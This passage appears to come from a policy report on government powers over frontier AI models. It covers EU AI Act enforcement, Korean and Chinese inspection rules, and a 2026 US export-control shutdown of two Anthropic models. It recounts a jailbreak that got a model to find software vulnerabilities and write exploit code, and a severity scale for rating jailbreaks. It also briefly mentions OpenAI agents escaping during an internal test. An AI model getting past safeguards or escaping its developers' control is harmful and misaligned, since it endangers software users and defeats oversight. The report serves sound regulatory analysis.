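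The Commission's power to order interim measures has a weak legal foundation. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention such measures. They let the Commission adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and the Commission included the interim power in the regulation it adopted under those provisions. A developer could argue that the Commission may not use a procedural regulation to give itself a power that the legislature did not grant. The objection is serious because an order keeping a model off the market goes well beyond procedure.

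The Commission might argue that the Act already allows urgent action, but the Act's procedural rules give that argument only limited support. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. Authorities must give a company reasons for a measure, tell it how to appeal, and allow it at least 10 working days to give its views beforehand. They may skip the prior hearing in urgent cases, but this exception presupposes that they already have a power to act.

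The regulation allows interim measures "before opening proceedings" but doesn't mention measures taken after proceedings open. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and a new danger then appears, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it is too late for interim measures. Although they did not write it, the drafters probably meant that the Commission need not wait for proceedings to open.

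### Premises, and the stronger powers over AI systems

The AI Office's right to enter premises took effect with the 2026 amendments, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July. The right applies to certain AI systems but not to models as such. It would normally cover OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude app, since each company built its product on its own model.

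National authorities supervise most other AI systems with the powers they use for ordinary products, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. Under Regulation 2019/1020, they can make unannounced inspections, enter business premises and obtain samples. Article 79 of the AI Act adds a procedure for systems that present a risk. The authority evaluates the system and, if it finds a breach, orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't act, the authority must ban or restrict the system on its national market, or withdraw or recall it. Other member states and the Commission can then object.

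The amendments give the AI Office the same powers over the systems it supervises, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. As a result, the office has stronger powers over a chatbot than over the model it runs on.

| Power | General-purpose models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, with a fine for refusal | Yes, but a company may ignore a "simple request" |
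| Examine the product | Yes, up to weights and employee-level access | Yes, including orders to explain how it works |
| Enter premises and question staff there | No | Yes, at sites in the Union |
| Order a company to preserve documents | Not in Articles 91 to 93 | Yes |
| Withdraw or recall | By a request, with a fine for refusal | By an order, and the AI Office can ban the system if the company refuses |
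| Recover the cost of supervision | Not in Articles 91 to 93 | Yes, in cases of non-compliance |

Regulation 2019/1020 allows authorities to order that access to a website be restricted when a product poses a serious risk and no other measure would work. In principle, the AI Office could use this power against a chatbot whose maker ignored a recall.

These powers do not fully make up for the weaker ones over models. The AI Office can open an investigation only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the company has broken the rules for AI systems, and the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A ban on ChatGPT also would not stop other companies' products from using the same model through OpenAI's API.

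### The fine and the courts

Article 101, as published by the European Commission, caps fines at the higher of 3% of worldwide turnover and €15 million, whether the provider gave a misleading answer or refused a recall. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 has no such tier. Mondaq lists those figures as the fines for misleading answers about AI systems, which fall under a different article.

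If $T$ is the company's turnover in the previous year, the maximum fine is the larger of $0.03T$ and €15 million. The two are equal when

$$T = \frac{€15\text{ million}}{0.03} = €500\text{ million}.$$

Below that point the fixed sum applies, so the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be more than €9 billion. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer has made, including those in the code of practice.

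The ceiling on fines may be too low to guarantee that a large company obeys a recall. Suppose a company with €20 billion in turnover earned €3 billion a year in Europe from the model the Commission wanted withdrawn. Paying the maximum fine of €600 million and keeping the model on sale could be cheaper than obeying. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which usually means a sum that grows with each day of disobedience, but it does not clearly empower the Commission to impose one on a model developer. The Commission could try to fine each new refusal separately, however, and most companies would hesitate to defy a regulator openly in a market of that size.

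Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can see the documents cited in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the Commission's unredacted file, except its internal papers, if they agree not to share it with the developer. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

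The developer can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. For other decisions, such as one demanding access to the weights, it reviews whether the Commission acted lawfully. A developer could probably also challenge a request to withdraw its model, since refusing exposes it to a fine, though Article 93 does not call such a request a decision. Bringing a case doesn't suspend the Commission's decision, so a developer that wants to keep its model on sale in the meantime has to persuade the judges to suspend the decision.

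### Staff

The unit that supervises the most capable models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, puts the number at 37 and adds that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The AI Office has about 145 employees in total. An AI researcher quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimates that about 35 of them work on the most powerful models and that the job probably needs more than 150. The think tank Pour Demain similarly recommended at least 160 by 2030.

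In July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The existing unit would have about 75 people if all of them joined it, but 38 is so close to the unit's reported size that AP may have been describing its current staff. Dagens PS attributes slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which can't match industry salaries.

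The estimates of 150 and 160 come from people who want stronger enforcement, and neither is based on experience, since nobody had done the job before August. Still, a comparison with the evaluators inside the companies suggests that the unit is understaffed. METR assigned six people to Anthropic alone. At that rate, 36 officials could cover six developers if they did nothing else, but they also have to read the replies to the August questions. Outside experts can help with testing, but officials must still choose them, judge their findings and defend the result in court.

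A small staff limits some of the Commission's powers more than others. A few people can write an information request, but checking the answer takes many more. With its present staff, the Commission can probably examine one or two developers thoroughly, but it would struggle to test every new frontier model, especially when companies release several in a year. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission shouldn't spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. Her warning is reasonable, but following it would add to the work of a unit that is already short of people.

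### Pressure from Washington

Most of the leading developers are American, and President Donald Trump has threatened to retaliate when the EU fines American technology companies. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the administration might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

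The threat doesn't change the Commission's legal powers, but it could make them politically harder to use. An order to withdraw an American company's leading model would provoke the US government far more than a request for documents, so if the threat works, the Commission is most likely to hold back on its most severe measures, and outsiders might never know why. Civil society groups that wrote to the Commission before August argued that it has to use penalties where they are justified, because otherwise nobody will take the rules seriously.

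The Commission has not publicly backed away from enforcement. It announced the Google fine despite the risk of retaliation, and Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Opening proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be better evidence of its resolve than the fine or the promise.

### The preference for dialogue

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. This makes sense for a small unit because dialogue takes little staff time, and developers may speak more freely when they aren't preparing for a fine. It also lets officials learn about a technology that changes faster than they can write rules for it. Matthieu Delescluse, who has led the unit since January, has said that it already talks to most developers of the most advanced models and can move to formal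 requests if necessary.

Critics worry that the Commission will keep talking instead of acting. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter sent before August, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. In November another group of organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, asking the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for more capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, as Uuk reports.

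The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is a rough comparison. Its main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. The early cases led to no fines in their first year, but platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. The team enforcing that law was larger than the Commission's AI team and had experience from competition cases. If the Commission opens proceedings over the escaped agents by January, it will have moved at a similar pace with fewer people.

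Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the Commission is too timid. It has also not announced any evaluation, which deserves more attention because testing a model is its main way to check what a developer has told it. The Act allows a compliance evaluation when information requests have not produced enough, and Virkkunen said in November that the Commission lacked a full picture of the incidents. If the latest replies don't complete that picture, the Commission will have a strong case for asking to test the models.

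## Inspection and suspension powers in South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the Ministry of Science and ICT to enter a company's premises, examine its records and order it to stop breaking the Act. But the ministry has promised to hold back most investigations and fines for at least a year. China has had inspection and suspension powers over public generative AI services since 2023, and uses its rules for political control as well as safety.

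### What Korean officials may do

Under Article 40 of the Act, the ministry may investigate a company that it suspects of a breach. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the suspected breach must concern the labelling of AI-generated output, the safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation, or the duties for "high-impact AI". These are systems that could seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, medical devices, hiring and lending. Officials can investigate on site, examine business and operational records, and compel the company to hand over data. The paper does not mention model weights or test access, so a Korean investigation would probably involve mostly checking documents, whereas the European Commission can test the model itself.

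The Act requires companies to create some of those documents. A provider of high-impact AI must have plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users, and put people in charge of oversight. It must keep the records for five years, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Under Article 32, a company whose model crosses the computing threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor accidents and send the results to the ministry. These duties do not amount to prior approval. Companies decide before release whether their AI is high-impact, and may ask the ministry to confirm.

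Industry disliked the investigation clause from the start. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* describes fears that a report of a missing label could trigger an investigation, and that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. Asia Business Daily later reported that the ministry had responded with a draft decree listing cases in which it could skip an investigation. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, also asked the government to clarify how it would use the power.

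If an investigation confirms a breach, the ministry can issue a corrective or suspension order. The law firm Cooley writes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) that the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, while Future of Privacy Forum and Park tie the orders to violations of the Act. The second reading seems more likely, because the order follows an investigation into a suspected breach. Under that reading, the ministry could not use the Act to suspend a dangerous service whose provider had met all its duties. The Commission's interim measures have the same limit.

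Another statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez, who surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including Korean ones, cites the phrase as an example of how lawmakers treat stopping AI as a technical matter. Perez thinks it matters more to settle who may order a stop, on what evidence, and who is responsible if it comes too late.

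### Fines and foreign companies

Under the AI Basic Act, the ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying an order. A company that breaks the high-impact rules can be fined only if it then ignores a corrective order, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026).

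For a large developer the sum is trivial. Foreign companies with worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won a year must appoint a local representative. For a company exactly at that threshold, the maximum fine is

$$\frac{30\text{ million}}{1\text{ trillion}} = 0.003\%$$

of annual revenue, which it earns in about 16 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its turnover for a breach of the rules on general-purpose models, a thousand times as much. Korean civil society groups called the penalties a slap on the wrist in Segye Ilbo's *모호한 규제·거래비 상승… 리스크 안고 ‘불안한 출발’* (2026). The criticism is fair for companies such as Google. A start-up would feel the fine more, and an order to change or stop its only product could cost it far more than the fine.

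A foreign company can also fall under the representative rule because of its AI revenue or its number of Korean users. OpenAI and Google both qualified when the Act took effect, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The ministry can question the representative in Korea, but most of the developer's researchers, servers and records remain abroad, where Korean officials can't inspect them on their own authority. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* reports doubts that Korea could easily regulate foreign services such as Grok, the chatbot then at the centre of a controversy over deepfakes of children. Because the fine is so small, a foreign developer's compliance with an order depends largely on its wish to stay on good terms with the government.

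Even so, Korea has gone further than many countries in a similar position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions in the study were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had power to act on their findings.

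### The first year in Korea

During the grace period, the ministry will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights abuses, but the duties already apply. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), the lawyer Lee Keun-woo advises companies to write down why they think their AI is not high-impact, since otherwise they can't prove they checked.

A slow start is reasonable, since only 2% of 101 Korean AI start-ups had a working compliance system shortly before the Act took effect, according to a survey that Segye Ilbo cites. But the ministry also promotes the industry it regulates. ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026) reports that ministry official Kim Kyung-man told reporters in January that more than 80% of the Act's provisions were about promotion, and that in practice no AI yet fell under the stricter rules.

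Kim's claim that no model in the world met the criteria for the safety duties is hard to accept for frontier models. The duties apply to models that took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology and could have broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5 \times 10^{26}$ for xAI's Grok 4. But Park calls such figures speculative, and the ministry may have relied on the criterion about serious effects. Developers have released more capable models since then, and the ministry may be able to apply the duties to them by revising its judgement, without any change in the law.

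The meaning of high-impact AI is also in dispute. Kim said that the term covered only fully automatic systems, such as cars that drive themselves even in an emergency, and excluded tools that help a person decide on a job applicant or a loan. Lee is more cautious, arguing that the rules probably still apply if an employee merely signs off on the AI's ranking of applicants.

A company might even escape the Act altogether. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, Kim Dong-won (2026) reports an example from Kang Ji-won, another lawyer. A lender that builds its own model to assess loan applications could argue that it provides loans and doesn't "provide" AI to anyone. Kang did not endorse that reading and wants the law to rule it out. If the argument succeeded, the ministry would have no breach to investigate, even though the model affected every applicant.

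Park blames part of the confusion on the ministry. After Parliament passed the Act, the ministry used decrees and guidelines to spare businesses that merely use AI, and shifted many of their duties to developers and distributors. Park objects that a developer then has to protect large business customers who often control how the system runs. An inspector could find good records at the developer and still learn little about how the customer used the model.

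The Korean press does not seem to have reported any investigation or order under Article 40. Since the ministry said it would hold back during the grace period, this is weak evidence of how it will behave once that period ends, in January 2027 at the earliest. The rules may also have changed by then. A 50-member study group has discussed amendments since March. A working group began drafting them in September and was considering alternative texts for the most disputed points, according to Lee Na-yeon's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (2026). The government is also revising its guidelines to make the high-impact criteria more specific, as Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026) reports.

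### DeepSeek and the privacy regulator

One AI service has already been partly suspended in South Korea, but under a different law. In February 2025, eleven months before the AI Basic Act took effect, the Personal Information Protection Commission announced a temporary halt to new downloads of the chatbot app of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the commission was concerned about possible breaches of the country's privacy law. A month earlier, the commission had announced plans for preliminary on-site inspections of AI services, including agents.

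In the EU's terms this was a withdrawal without a recall, and it did not affect the model weights that DeepSeek had already published. Still, the regulator acted on suspected breaches without waiting for a new AI law. For many everyday harms, an established regulator may be able to act sooner than a new one. But privacy law is poorly suited to dangers such as a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, because the model's developer may have handled personal data properly.

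### China's rules for public AI services

China has no general AI law. Scholars drafted one in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted. The authorities instead regulate particular uses of AI. Their rules have covered recommendation algorithms since March 2022, "deep synthesis" (which includes deepfakes) since January 2023, generative AI services since August 2023, and the labelling of AI-generated content since September 2025.

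China's inspection power is in the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes these rules as centralised and focused on national security. Under Article 17, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Article 19 lets the authorities inspect generative AI services. The provider must cooperate and give any technical help the inspectors need. It must also explain the sources, size and types of its training data, how it labelled the data, and how its algorithms work.

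Where no other statute sets a penalty, the authorities can issue warnings and order a provider to correct a breach under Article 21. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. If a service offered from abroad breaks the rules, the national internet regulator can have other organisations take technical measures against it under Article 20.

China's powers are stronger on paper than Korea's. Article 19 does not require officials to suspect a breach before they inspect, and a provider that refuses to correct one can have its service suspended, whereas in Korea the penalty for disobedience is a fine of about $20,000. But the measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They could therefore fail to cover an incident like the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which happened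 during an internal test.

China's experience counts somewhat against the fear that such powers would destroy an AI industry. Schwab and colleagues note that the most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China, so three years of filing and inspection rules have not kept Chinese developers from building them. Those developers might have advanced faster without the rules, and they also had a large home market and strong state support.

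It is much harder to draw lessons about safety from China. Article 4 of the measures requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The same article also bans content involving terrorism, violence and false information. Under Article 19, an official can ask where a company got its training data whether the official is looking for instructions for making weapons or for criticism of the Communist Party. A government could copy the inspection clause without the content rules, but it would still need a way to stop officials from using a safety inspection to punish speech, such as a narrow list of permitted grounds and a court willing to enforce it.

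## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two frontier models off the market, although no American AI law gives officials the power to recall a model. The department sent Anthropic a confidential letter under export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Within five hours the company had shut the models down for every customer in the world. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

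### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted organisations use Anthropic's best hacking models to find flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack.

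Two people close to Anthropic said the government knew about the release of Fable 5 in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites one who said the company had notified officials several times and they had not objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites another who said the government had helped test the model and approved its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before the launch. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

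Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, set off the crisis. Its researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

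On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. in Washington they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified "national security threat", an Anthropic source told Axios. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). A letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

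Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, wherever that person was, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. He did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by cutting off everyone.

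Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and used a ban on foreigners to get a ban on everyone. That fits with their having just spent hours asking for a full withdrawal. But it makes export control an unreliable recall power, because a company that could verify its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans under the same letter.

### The evidence for the order

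In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, Reuters reported. He gave no facts to show why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Officials and advisers gave fuller reasons in public and to journalists. David Sacks, a former White House AI official who still advises the administration, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Another official said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin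 blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). That last reason doesn't depend on a jailbreak, so it would justify holding back any model with similar hacking skills, however good its safeguards.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had given attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that many weaker ones could identify them too, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the shutdown did not deprive attackers of any capability Amazon had found.

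Anthropic ran the tests itself, but at least one outsider who read the report agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would ask. Still, Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, understated the finding. It described only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the company did not mention the exploit code until 30 June.

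The tests also can't rule out that a similar jailbreak would have unlocked more. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, so officials could reasonably treat a small flaw in those safeguards as a warning. Anthropic answers that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing before release. The government never published a technical assessment that would let outsiders judge which position is right.

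Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had carried out the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had prompted the order, though they may have reached that view only after 12 June.

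### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and the two sides negotiated for two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it, but Fable 5 remained barred. The list covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

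Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his announcement that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Export law no longer restricted access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic continued to work with the government on which Glasswing partners would get it.

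Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also increases the number of harmless requests blocked during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that the technique was no use to attackers, the change made the product slightly worse for customers and added very little safety.

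Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its staff available to help. It committed to notifying officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, sharing its threat reports before publication, and setting aside computing power for government research.

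No statute requires Anthropic to do any of this, but Lutnick tied the promises to the return of the models. In his letter of 30 June, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". The company had given the government testing access voluntarily before June, but now it could lose its main product in an afternoon if officials decided it was not cooperating enough.

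It is still unclear what standard Anthropic had to meet. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. The members asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models in the same way, and who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria. When the controls ended, Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had satisfied the department.

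### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts think no developer can build them, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no developer could release a frontier model.

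In early July Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been working on with its Glasswing partners, who include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that are already available?
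- **Breadth:** on how many different targets and types of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, for instance because the model revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

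Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have been severe, assuming that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw, so an attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the June jailbreak would probably have been scored CJS-0. Officials who thought it was a cyber weapon would have scored it much higher, so the scale alone would not have settled the argument. But it would have focused both sides on whether other models could do the same thing, which they could have tested quickly.

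One disadvantage of measuring against available tools is that the score falls whenever a competitor releases a comparable model, even if attacks are becoming easier overall. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models also has an interest in a low number. Government testers could check the scores, but only a law could set the level at which officials may order a model withdrawn.

Anthropic also opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls it more transparent than most, because researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may warn other developers. But the programme does not pay researchers, and it covers only cyber jailbreaks, not those that could help someone make a biological weapon.

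### Export law as a recall power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, without the public consultation normally required for a new regulation. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Kessler told the House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, do not have to approve the letters. The European Commission, by contrast, would normally have to hear the developer first.

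The letter had two legal bases, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities give the finding of such a risk some factual basis. But the order covered every foreign national, including Canadian accountants and the staff of French hospitals, and the firm knows of no precedent for using the section to impose such a broad ban.

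The other was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they believe the Act requires before imposing such a control. Kessler answered in July that there had been no interagency review and that the department hadn't needed one.

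More basically, using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. Sending the weights abroad would clearly be an export. The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends prompts and gets answers, without seeing the model's weights or source code.

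Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call that exchange a release. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.

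The government has two possible replies. The first is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way, so it can't easily claim that answers reveal nothing. But in a similar case, the rules on deemed exports leave out the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

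The second reply treats the answers as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled items. Rozenshtein raised this possibility in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), three days after the order, and called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. To justify banning all answers, including help with a recipe, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block the dangerous ones. An objection in Harvard Law Review is that Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, and didn't identify any controlled item that they would help someone build.

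Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He seems right about most of the order. It was probably lawful as applied to foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with the weights. Its legal basis was much weaker as applied to the public, although public access was what had alarmed the government.

Export law would be even less useful against an open-weight model. The regulations exempt software that a company has already made widely available, and according to Harvard Law Review, even Anthropic might plausibly claim the exemption. A developer whose weights anyone can download would have a stronger claim.

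### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, challenged the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. The company had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described as "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the export control statute, and it also raised free speech claims. It asked the court to cancel the order and bar the government from enforcing it.

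The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". An emergency order can achieve everything officials want and end before a judge reviews it. Because there was no ruling in this case, the next company to receive such a letter will know little more about its legality than Anthropic did.

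### What the shutdown cost

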